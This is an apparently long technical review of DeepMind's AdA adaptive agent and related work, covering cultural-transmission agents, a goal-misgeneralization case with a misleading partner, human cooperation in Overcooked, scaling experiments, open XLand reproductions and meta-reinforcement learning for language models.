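Before AdA, DeepMind had built an agent that learned by watching a partner. Several of AdA's designers, including Edward Hughes, worked on it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) opens with images of the agent finding a human player's avatar, following it around a course and repeating the route after the human has gone. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues published a later version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, in *Nature Communications* in 2023.

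This agent, introduced earlier, has to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. It gains 1 point for the first sphere and for each correct sphere after that, and loses 1 point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, so a partner that knows the order is valuable.

During training, the agent's partner was a scripted expert that appeared and disappeared at random. When the expert was absent, the agent could keep scoring only if it remembered the route. The researchers also trained the agent to predict where its partner was, so that it would learn to pay attention to it, but this training gave no reward for following.

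Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent learned from its partner with the following formula:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

CT stands for cultural transmission, and E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway through or never appears. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves has an A_full of 20 and an A_half of 10, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20 both times, so its CT is 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of about 0.

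The trained agent relied heavily on the expert's demonstration. Each task had two equally good solutions, because the spheres could be visited in the correct order or its reverse. In 1,000 trials where the agent had watched an expert go one way, every correct lap it completed went in the same direction.

For the tests of "real-time imitation of a human", a member of the research team, who knew the correct order, played each test task alone. The researchers then replayed the recording as the agent's partner, with collisions turned off so that the agent couldn't get in the way. The tests were more limited than the phrase suggests, because the agent followed in real time but the human's part was already fixed.

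These tests show that the agent could follow a person's movements, which differ from a scripted expert's, and remember the route. They don't show that it could cooperate with a person, because the movements were recorded and couldn't change in response to the agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues also point out that they used only one human player, so they can't say how well the agent would follow people in general.

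### A partner that leads the wrong way

The agent's reliance on its partner became a problem when the partner was wrong, as in the goal misgeneralization example described earlier. Shah and colleagues, who learned of the case from Hughes, call the misleading partner an "anti-expert".

If the partner leads the agent to 20 spheres and every one after the first is wrong, the agent scores 1 − 19 = −18. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to follow the partner to the first two spheres, notice the penalty and start looking for the correct order on its own.

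They contrasted this with a failure of capability, in which the agent got stuck near the edge of the map after they turned its view upside down. With the anti-expert, the agent still found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had a bot demonstrate a wrong route for half an episode, then removed the bot. The agent kept repeating the wrong route on its own. It remembered the demonstration well but had not learned from the penalties.

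The agent learned to follow its partner because every expert it met in training was close to perfect, so following the expert earned almost the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order. The curriculum may have strengthened this habit. Without the curriculum, an agent trained in a simple world eventually learned to find the correct order by experiment, and its CT fell back towards 0. For the final agent, the curriculum adjusted task difficulty to keep CT between 0.75 and 0.85, where the expert remained useful.

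One could object to calling this goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues require that an agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Bhoopchand and colleagues show an episode in which the final agent fails the task without a partner, so it may have lacked the skill to discover the order by itself. However, it could have avoided most of the penalties without that skill if it had stopped following its partner.

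Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy. AdA trained with partners ranging from a random player to recent copies of itself, so it would not have benefited from trusting every partner. But AdA and its partner always had the same goal, and DeepMind reports no test with a skilled partner pursuing a different one.

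### People as partners in Overcooked

Among experiments with live human partners, a 2025 study by Jha and colleagues used the training most similar to AdA's. They used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Researchers usually train and test agents on the same few kitchens. Jha and colleagues instead wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts, and trained an agent on its layouts for 3 billion steps using only self-play. They call the method cross-environment cooperation (CEC).

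They recruited 80 people online, 40 for each of two difficult kitchens that CEC had not trained on. Each person played several rounds with different agents in random order and rated each partner. The main competitors had all trained on the kitchen used in the test:

| Agent | Training layouts | Training partners | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | The test kitchen | Itself | Below CEC |
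| FCP | The test kitchen | Several separately trained agents, saved at different stages | Below CEC |
| E3T | The test kitchen | A copy of itself with some random actions | Above CEC |
| CEC | Many other kitchens | Itself | Between FCP and E3T |

CEC did better than FCP with new people in a kitchen that was new to CEC but where FCP had trained with a variety of partners. The difference was statistically significant. Training on varied layouts had apparently taught CEC something about cooperation that didn't depend on a particular partner. FCP and E3T scored nothing in any of 100 newly generated kitchens, even with other agents as partners.

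People also preferred CEC to E3T, even though they scored lower with it. They rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may have lost points by adapting to people who played badly. A version of CEC with extra training on the test kitchen also received significantly better ratings than E3T, but it did worse than the original CEC on newly generated kitchens.

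The result is encouraging for AdA, which also trained in self-play on a huge variety of tasks. But Jha and colleagues cite earlier work by Ruhdorfer and colleagues in which agents trained on generated kitchens cooperated poorly with new partners in new layouts. This may be partly because the generator could produce impossible kitchens.

The two settings also differ in what the players have to learn. The recipe in Overcooked stays the same from kitchen to kitchen, so CEC only had to adapt a familiar task to a new kitchen and a new partner. AdA and a human partner might both have to discover the rules while working out what the other was doing. However, AdA could use several trials to get used to the same person.

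AdA's probe tasks already include 3D versions of three Overcooked kitchens. Coordination Ring is based on a layout that Jha and colleagues used with people. Forced Coordination would be an especially useful test with a human partner, because neither player can reach all the objects, so AdA could not score well by doing everything itself.

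## How performance grew with model size, memory and tasks

DeepMind trained versions of AdA with different network sizes, memory lengths and sets of training tasks to measure how each affected performance. Larger networks, longer memories and more training tasks generally raised scores on unseen tasks, especially in episodes of several trials. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls the trends for size and memory "scaling laws", a term from language-model research for formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation used to train it.

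The experiments had different set-ups. Model sizes here count only Transformer parameters unless marked as totals.

| What DeepMind varied | Values compared | Model size | Task pool | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Seven sizes | 6M to 265M | 25 billion | 75 billion |
| Memory length | 600, 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200 steps | 23M | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Size of the task pool | 200 million and 25 billion tasks | 23M and 75M | As compared | 25 billion |
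| Terrain | 4,000 worlds and one empty room | 6M to 75M | 200 and 250 million | 23 billion |
| Trials per training episode | Up to 6 and up to 24 | 23M | 200 million | 50 billion |

All these agents trained with no-op filtering, the simpler curriculum. All except those in the empty room also had the same 23M-parameter teacher for their first four billion steps. Scores can be compared only within a row.

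### Seven model sizes

The seven models had 6, 23, 42, 57, 75, 169 and 265 million Transformer parameters, and between 41 and 533 million in total. DeepMind kept the number of layers at six, because adding layers would also have lengthened the memory. It widened each layer instead, from 288 numbers per step in the smallest model to 1,920 in the largest. The parts outside the Transformer also grew, from 35 million parameters to 268 million, so the gains may not have come entirely from the larger Transformer.

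Larger models scored higher after the same number of steps. The improvement was greatest at the 20th percentile, which suggests that size helped most on tasks where the smaller models did badly.

DeepMind plotted the scores on unusual axes. The horizontal axis shows log(size), so each doubling of the model takes up the same distance. The vertical axis shows −log(1 − score), where 1 − score is the shortfall from a perfect score. On this axis, the step from 0 to 0.9 is as long as the step from 0.9 to 0.99, because each cuts the shortfall to a tenth. A straight line means that multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor always divides the shortfall by a fixed factor. That is a power law:

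shortfall = c × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of Transformer parameters, c is a constant, and α determines how fast the shortfall shrinks.

DeepMind's points lie roughly on straight lines, with steeper ones for episodes of more trials. The median scores below are approximate readings from the chart:

| | Score at 6M | Score at 265M | Shortfall | Shortfall divided by | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
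| One trial | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Thirteen trials | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.23 → 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.40 |

The last column is log(factor) / log(265/6), using the factor from the column before it. With these values, doubling the model's size cuts the shortfall by about 7% in one-trial episodes and 24% in thirteen-trial episodes.

DeepMind concludes that a larger model helps adaptation more than it helps first attempts, but this depends on how one measures the gain. The score rose by almost the same amount with one trial (0.16) as with thirteen (0.18). The plotted lines differ so much in slope because the thirteen-trial scores are closer to 1, where the axis stretches small differences.

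In the same readings, the smallest model scored 0.77 on its thirteenth trial, while the largest scored 0.65 on its first. Twelve earlier trials therefore raised the score more than having 44 times as many Transformer parameters did.

### How far to trust the slopes

The steeper slope is also less certain. If the reading of 0.95 is off by 0.01 either way, α could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.46. Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. DeepMind trained each model only once, but when it trained a 23M agent five times, the median scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.04. A drop of that size, from 0.95 to 0.91, would nearly double the shortfall.

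The vertical axis also sets the ceiling at a score of 1, although that is only the best result of a fine-tuned copy of AdA. A model that scored above 1 could not be plotted. If the best possible reward were 5% higher on every task, the thirteen-trial shortfall would fall by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4.6 (from 0.28 to 0.10 in the same units), and the one-trial shortfall by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5.

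*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives two reasons why the lines aren't perfectly straight. All the models were still improving, though more slowly, and they all had the same small teacher, which was larger than the smallest student but less than a tenth of the size of the largest.

### The same amount of computation

A large model uses more computation per step than a small one, so training both for 75 billion steps uses much more computation for the large one. DeepMind therefore also compared the models' scores after each had used the same amount of computation.

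"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" counted training computation in two ways. The broader count included both learning, in which the program updates the agent's weights, and acting, in which copies of the agent play the games, including those used to choose tasks. The narrower count included only learning.

| Transformer parameters | Steps at 2 × 10²⁰ operations, learning and acting | Steps at 1 × 10²⁰ operations, learning only |
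|---|---|---|
| 6M | 97 billion | 92 billion |
| 23M | 44 billion | 76 billion |
| 42M | 27 billion | 65 billion |
| 57M | 23 billion | 58 billion |
| 75M | 18 billion | 51 billion |
| 169M | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| 265M | 5 billion | 23 billion |

On the broader count, performance peaked at a model size of around 57M (141 million parameters in total) and fell for larger models. But this budget allowed the 265M model only five billion steps, four billion of them with the teacher. It had barely begun to train without the teacher, so its low score shows that the budget was too small for it.

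The result also depends on the computation needed for acting, which grew unusually fast with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose 37-fold, from 0.7 to 27.4 billion operations per step, while the computation needed for learning rose about fourfold, from 1.1 to 4.4 billion. DeepMind suspected that its hardware handled acting inefficiently, because an acting agent sends one step at a time through the Transformer, whereas learning processes 80 steps together.

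The network's published dimensions suggest that most of the computation for acting went into converting stored inputs. The memory stores the inputs to each layer, and the network must convert them into two lists, called keys and values, before it can use them. In the largest model, converting 300 stored inputs in each of six layers takes 2 × 1,920 × 3,840 × 300 × 6 operations, or about 26.5 billion, which is nearly all the computation reported for acting. During learning, one such conversion can serve 80 steps. If this explanation is right, storing the keys and values would have avoided most of the computation for acting.

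Performance kept rising up to the largest model under the narrower count of computation, though less steeply than when models were compared after the same number of steps. This count leaves out some computation that DeepMind used, but it is probably a better guide to how an efficient version of the program would perform.

Neither count shows which model size is best at other compute budgets. Based on the published number of operations per step, the final single-player AdA used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, ten times the budget at which the 57M model did best. The best model size usually increases with the budget.

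### Longer memory

DeepMind compared agents that stored 100, 300 (the usual setting), 500 and 700 steps per layer. Across six layers, these settings can in theory reach back 600, 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200 steps, which is 80 seconds to a little over nine minutes of playing time.

Scores rose with memory length, again most clearly at the 20th percentile and in episodes with many trials. Agents with longer memories also scored higher when computation was equal, even though the agent with the longest memory took only 8 billion steps and the one with the shortest took 31 billion.

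Longer memories helped even when shorter ones should have been enough. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, which fits within a theoretical reach of 1,800, yet scores in five-trial episodes kept rising as the reach grew to 4,200. The theoretical reach assumes that each layer passes old information on to the next. A layer can look directly at only the last 40 seconds with 300 stored steps, or the last 93 seconds with 700, and anything older must come through summaries made by the layers below. DeepMind concludes that the Transformer uses information more easily when it can look it up directly than when it receives it through these summaries.

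### Adapting for more than half an hour

AdA's training episodes had at most six trials, and agents trained this way stopped improving after about thirteen trials. To test whether the training or the memory caused this limit, DeepMind changed each separately in a 23M-parameter agent.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" raised the maximum number of training trials from 6 to 24 and extended the memory's reach from 1,800 steps to 7,200. To avoid extra computation in the Transformer, it added a small recurrent network that summarised recent history at every step. The Transformer stored only a fraction of these summaries, so the same number of records covered four times as much play. The recurrent network made little difference by itself.

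| | Memory of 1,800 steps | Memory of 7,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 training trials | Stops improving after about 13 trials | No better |
| Up to 24 training trials | Much better in later trials | Best |

With a longer memory and more training trials, the agent kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes (48 trials of 40 seconds take 32 minutes). The number of training trials had the larger effect, and the longer memory was useless without more of them. Training doesn't reward an agent for using information from ten trials ago if the agent never needs that information.

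*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* argues that this agent combines knowledge from many trials rather than just copying and adjusting its last attempt. The advantage of the longer memory supports this, because an agent that relied only on the previous trial would need at most 300 steps of memory. But the 7,200-step memory covers only 16 minutes, or 24 of the longest trials. In the second half of a 32-minute episode, the agent could no longer access its earliest discoveries and had to rely on what it had done since.

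This longer-lasting adaptation belongs to an experimental 23M agent, not to either of the two main versions of AdA.

### More tasks

Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on unseen tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The difference was larger for the 75M model than for the 23M one, and larger at the 20th percentile than at the median. DeepMind suggests that large models are especially likely to overfit a small pool, learning its particular tasks instead of skills that carry over to new ones.

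A pool of 200 million tasks could be too small even though an agent training on it would seldom have met the same task twice. No-op filtering runs each task it accepts for 30 episodes. If these average 3.5 trials, the midpoint between 1 and 6, and each trial has at least 75 steps, an agent can train on at most about 3.2 million tasks in 25 billion steps, less than 2% of even the small pool.

Individual worlds and games did repeat, however. The small pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. If the agent trained on 3.2 million tasks spread evenly over the pool, it played each game about 64 times and saw each world about 800 times. In the large pool, the figures would be about 6 and 64. The agent could therefore have overfit by memorizing a world's layout or a game's rules. DeepMind increased the number of worlds and games together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

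### Many terrains or one empty room

DeepMind also tested whether larger models help when the tasks are physically simple. One group of agents trained in 4,000 worlds with varied terrain, and the other in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of the starting objects. Both groups used 50,000 games, and DeepMind tested each on the kind of tasks it had trained on.

With varied terrain, scores rose with model size up to the largest model tested, at 75M parameters. In the empty room, they rose up to 42M and then fell. DeepMind interprets this as a sign that simple tasks can limit the benefit of a larger model.

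The evidence is limited. The empty-room group had only four models, so the fall after 42M comes from a single run of the 57M model. The two groups also had different teachers. The varied-terrain agents had the usual one, while the empty-room teacher was the last of more than six generations of distilled agents, starting with agents trained on XLand 1.0. DeepMind acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the terrain. A student whose teacher is already very good at simple tasks might gain little from extra size.

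The explanation is still plausible and fits the results for pool size. To test it properly, researchers would need to use the same teacher for both groups, or no teacher, and train several agents of each size.

### A trend, not yet a law

DeepMind published charts with roughly straight lines, but it did not show that AdA followed a scaling law, which would be useful for predicting the result of a large training run from smaller ones. Showing this would have required fitting a formula to the smaller models and checking it on a larger one, and DeepMind published no exponents and no such test.

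The ranges are also short. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the model sizes as covering three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the increase from 6M to 265M parameters is a factor of 44. The longest memory is only seven times the shortest. Many different curves look nearly straight over such ranges, so the charts support a trend of larger models and longer memories doing better under DeepMind's conditions, but they don't establish a scaling law.

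*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the research leading to AdA, states the claims more strongly. It presents a longer memory as most helpful when the task pool also grows, but DeepMind's memory experiment used only the small pool.

DeepMind's evidence was not unusually weak for its time. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) lists Jones's 2021 study of the game-playing program AlphaZero and a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues among the closest earlier work on scaling in reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that these studies didn't check their formulas on larger runs either.

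AdA's results were notable in 2023 mainly because larger networks had so often failed to help in reinforcement learning. The largest AdA had 533 million parameters and was, as far as its designers knew, the largest model anyone had trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. DreamerV3, an agent released the same month, also improved as it grew from 8 to 200 million parameters, but on Atari games much simpler than XLand, so probably not every kind of agent needs complex worlds to benefit from size. It was also unclear how to divide a budget between a larger model and longer training, and whether the trends would continue beyond the sizes DeepMind had tried.

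### Later results from scratch

Zheng and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether formulas fitted to smaller training runs could predict the results of larger ones, which the AdA study did not do. They trained agents on two games with generated levels, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. They fitted the formulas to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then compared the predictions with runs 10 and 100 times larger.

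Their choice of measure made a great difference. Average reward was hard to predict because it can jump when an agent learns one valuable skill. They used Elo instead, the rating system from chess. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, the one with more reward wins each level, and the win rates determine the ratings. In Craftax the fitted formula was:

Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀(operations) − 1,987

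At 10¹⁹ operations, the formula gives a rating of about 2,267. The trained agent reached 2,186, a difference of about 11 percentage points in win rate, and the error in Starpilot was almost the same. The formulas overestimated performance in both games but were still useful at 100 times the computation. The best model size also grew predictably, with the best network doing about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per frame for every tenfold increase in computation.

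In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which earned more. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from the additional practice it got for the same computation. They therefore argue that scaling laws shouldn't be expected in every environment. AdA's decline in the empty room could be a similar local reversal, but DeepMind didn't test a larger model there to check.

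In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to estimate the future reward of each action in simulated robot tasks. They studied how to divide a compute budget between widening the network and making more updates per piece of experience. Formulas fitted to some combinations of the two predicted how much experience new, larger combinations would need, with an average error of 18%. Compared with scaling both together, increasing only the network's width took 11% more experience to reach the same performance, and increasing only the updates took 26% more. The best balance differed between tasks, so a ratio measured in one task may not suit another.

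They also found one reason small networks can be hard to improve. These agents learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, and a small network's estimates generalise poorly. Averaging each update over more experience then makes the network fit those poor estimates more closely. Larger networks produced better estimates and could benefit from averaging over more experience.

DeepMind kept AdA at six layers, so its experiments don't show how a deeper network would perform. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) increased the depth of a different kind of agent from 4 layers to 64, and in some mazes to 1,024. Their agents had no hand-designed reward and learned to reach target positions by working out which actions tend to lead to which later states. Performance rose two- to fivefold in tasks with a robot arm and more than fiftyfold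 in some tasks with a humanoid body.

Performance improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze, agents with 64 layers collapsed at a wall, but agents with 256 layers learned to vault it. Linear extrapolation from the shallow networks would not have predicted these changes. The benefit also depended on the learning method, since standard algorithms that learn from temporal-difference errors gained nothing from more than four layers.

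Part of the benefit of a deeper network came from better exploration. The researchers had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. In reinforcement learning, a larger agent changes its own training data, so its progress is harder to predict than that of a language model learning from a fixed collection of text.

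Increasing model size seems to help less reliably when the training data are fixed in advance. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes Transformers trained on recorded experience from many environments. Performance improved substantially from 32 to 308 million parameters, but only slightly more at 736 million. The largest model was trained with smaller batches because hardware memory was limited, so size may not be the only reason for the plateau.

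### Reinforcement learning on language models

Most large-scale reinforcement learning now starts from a language model that has already learned from text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how such models improve on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

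R is the share of correct answers after C hours of computation, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first half and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. Performance levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0. This matters for reading AdA's charts, whose vertical axis has a maximum of 1, because scores that seem to be rising steadily towards that maximum can be about to level off below it.

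Khatri and colleagues' curve also distinguishes changes in training that raise the performance ceiling from those that only help a model approach it faster. AdA's charts combine these two benefits. More precise arithmetic in the final layer, for example, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues point out that longer training can't make up for a low ceiling. DeepMind stopped before any of its models had levelled off, so the larger AdA models may have had higher ceilings or may only have learned faster.

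Another problem is how much computation further scaling would take. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models: more reinforcement learning, and more computation when answering a question. On a mathematics exam, using 100 times as much computation to answer raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

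Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training computation because it began as a tiny part of the total. If it uses 1% as much computation as the earlier training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore expected only one or two more jumps after GPT-5 that would have a small effect on the total.

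The estimate relies on slopes read from a few company charts and on the assumption that training methods don't become more efficient, although Khatri and colleagues showed that they can. AdA never had such a low-compute phase, because it started with random weights and learned everything through reinforcement learning, either its own or its teacher's.

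## Open reproductions and later adaptive agents

DeepMind described AdA's training in detail but did not make the XLand environment public. As Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XLand-MiniGrid*, this meant that even researchers with enough computing power couldn't repeat the training. The ICML version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* links to a website and a video, but DeepMind does not appear to have released AdA's code or weights.

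Outside researchers therefore can't recalculate AdA's scores, rerun the comparison with human players or try AdA on tasks of their own. They also can't count how often it retries a combination of objects that has already failed. They can build a similar environment and train a new agent in it, but this tests the method rather than DeepMind's results.

OpenXLand, the framework by Brennan and colleagues, recreates the 3D worlds in the Unity game engine and includes standard learning algorithms as baselines. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, lists an abstract that describes it as a "robust implementation of XLand 2.0". XLand-MiniGrid uses 2D worlds instead so that it can run faster.

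### XLand-MiniGrid

Nikulin and colleagues kept the system of goals and production rules but moved it to a flat grid. In one of their tasks, the agent puts a blue pyramid next to a purple square, and a red circle replaces both. The agent then has to put the red circle next to a green circle. If the purple square ends up next to a yellow circle instead, the agent can no longer solve the task in that trial.

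| | XLand 2.0 | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3D terrain with physics | Flat grid with one to nine rooms |
| What the agent sees | First-person image | Codes for the type and colour of nearby tiles |
| Controls | Six groups of controls | Six actions: move forward, turn left or right, pick up, put down, toggle |
| Kinds of object | 12 | Up to 70 |
| Structure of a solution | Chain of one to four rules | Branching tree of rules |
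| Starting positions of objects | Same in every trial | Random in every trial |
| Goal | Always visible | Hidden in the main experiments |
| Players | One or two | One |

Random starting positions make XLand-MiniGrid a stricter test of memory than XLand 2.0 in one respect. An agent that has succeeded once in XLand 2.0 can do well by retracing its route, but in XLand-MiniGrid the route changes, so the agent has to remember which objects to combine.

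Hiding the goal also makes the tasks harder. AdA receives its goal code from the first step, but the grid agent has to discover what earns reward as well as how the objects behave. Nikulin and colleagues hid the goal to test pure trial-and-error learning. In a side experiment, they showed an agent the goal and all the rules, trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple tasks, but even with this information its 20th-percentile score was close to zero.

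The grid world's main advantage is its speed. One A100 graphics processor can train the baseline agent at almost a million steps a second. AdA's 100 billion steps took four weeks on 64 TPUs, or about 41,000 steps a second, but would take 28 hours at a million steps a second. Much of the difference comes from the simpler agent and the lack of images. When Nikulin and colleagues gave the agent the grid as a picture, training slowed to about 20,000 steps a second.

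### How the baseline agents did

The benchmark has four main sets of a million tasks each, called trivial, small, medium and high. Trivial tasks have a goal but no production rules. The other sets have progressively deeper rule trees, and a task can have up to 18 rules, including dead ends.

Nikulin and colleagues used Duan and colleagues' RL² method to train agents with a GRU as memory. They tested each agent on 4,096 tasks, with 25 trials per task, on a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms. They published the scores mainly as curves and described them as far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. On the high set, performance stayed poor even after a trillion training steps, which would have taken about 40 weeks at AdA's training speed.

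These results are consistent with DeepMind's. An agent with a plain GRU also failed to adapt in XLand 2.0, and Nikulin and colleagues call their baseline greatly simplified compared with AdA. But the trillion-step run shows that extensive, varied experience isn't enough to produce fast adaptation.

They also ran a test that DeepMind did not report for AdA. They removed some goal types from training, kept all rule types, and tested the agents on 4,096 tasks that used the removed goals. The agents did much worse on these tasks in all four sets, including the trivial one. AdA's test tasks combined goals and rules in new ways, but the individual goals may have been familiar.

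The result doesn't carry over directly to AdA. A grid agent that doesn't know its goal is likely to try whatever earned reward in training, so an unfamiliar type of goal is especially hard to find. AdA would at least be given the goal code. A similar experiment in XLand 2.0 could remove, for example, every goal that uses "see" from training, then test whether AdA could use the reward to work out what the code meant.

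### A record of 29,000 agents learning

Training an adaptive agent on recordings of other agents might take less compute. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) provides such recordings for 28,876 tasks from the medium set. The dataset contains about 113 billion steps from 2.5 billion trials and took 50,000 GPU-hours to produce.

The researchers first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the goals and rules visible, because agents trained from scratch often got no reward on the hardest tasks. They then hid the goals and rules and trained a separate copy of the agent on each task. Each copy trained in 8,192 parallel environments, and the dataset includes the full history from 32 of them. The researchers excluded tasks on which the final reward was below 0.3.

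The main method they tested is Algorithm Distillation. A Transformer reads part of an agent's learning history and predicts the agent's next action. Because the agent improves over the course of the history, the Transformer may learn to continue the improvement and not just copy a fixed way of playing. After training, the Transformer's weights stay fixed and it adapts using only its own recent history. Algorithm Distillation is different from the distillation used at the start of AdA's training.

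On 1,024 unseen tasks from the trivial set, the average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 trials. Models trained on the larger dataset reached a similar level but improved faster. The agents in the recordings finished with average rewards of around 0.9, though each had trained at length on its own task and the researchers had removed the worst results.

Agents trained with Algorithm Distillation do adapt in context, but slowly, whereas AdA made its biggest gain between the first and second trials. A plausible reason is that Algorithm Distillation copies agents that learned slowly, while AdA's training directly rewarded it for doing well within a few trials.

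The Transformer also did poorly on tasks it had trained on when the solution needed many rules, though it adapted when the solution needed few. A second method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from a random sample of experience. It failed to adapt even on trivial tasks, and Nikulin and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

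### Work on these methods in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to fix several of these weaknesses. *Vintix* (2025) makes learning histories easier to collect. The method starts with a competent agent, makes its actions mostly random and gradually reduces the randomness. The result resembles a recording of an agent learning, but doesn't require training a new agent for every task. *Vintix* extends this method to continuous control and trains one model on several domains.

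*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) argues for training on the recorded rewards as well as the recorded actions. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will lead to, so an agent can learn to choose better actions than the recorded ones.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses a problem similar to AdA's limited memory. It uses a second Transformer to repeatedly compress old experience into a fixed-size store. This method generally matched or beat ordinary Algorithm Distillation while using a much shorter history.

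XLand-MiniGrid has also become a test for other kinds of agent. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses the first 1,000 tasks in the medium set, with a large pretrained model to design extra rewards for steps towards the goal, which AdA never received. Scores depend on how much help the agent gets, so it is hard to say what the best result on the benchmark is. XLand-MiniGrid scores also can't be compared with AdA's, because DeepMind tested AdA in a different environment and measured it against a fine-tuned copy of itself.

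### Language models that learn over several attempts

The later training methods most similar to AdA's are for language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, to use up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. It then starts again from the same position with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Its weights don't change during testing.

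Training gives each action credit for what happens in later attempts:

credit = rest of this attempt + γ × next attempt + γ² × the attempt after that

Here γ was normally 0.6, so the next attempt was weighted by 0.6 and the one after that by 0.36. Within each attempt, a separate factor discounted rewards that took more moves to reach. AdA's training applied a single discount at every step. A separate γ lets researchers encourage exploration across attempts without changing the discount within them.

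Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the same model trained to succeed in a single attempt, using several reinforcement learning algorithms. The strongest was GiGPO, which LaMer also used. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts:

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
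| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop and much better by the third. An agent that gives up early success to gather information would produce this pattern. DeepMind did not find the same pattern in AdA.

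Another possible explanation is that LaMer got only a third as much practice at first attempts as the comparison model. With the same budget, LaMer trained on eight series of up to three attempts for each task, while the comparison model trained on 24 separate attempts. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell the same trained model that it had one attempt or three and see whether its first attempt changed. DeepMind tested AdA this way, with one trial and with eight.

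The scores also measure something different from AdA's. A series of attempts ends as soon as LaMer succeeds, so extra ones can only raise the percentage. Even a model that learned nothing from failure would score higher by varying its attempts. LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of the model trained on single attempts, so some of its advantage could come from variety alone.

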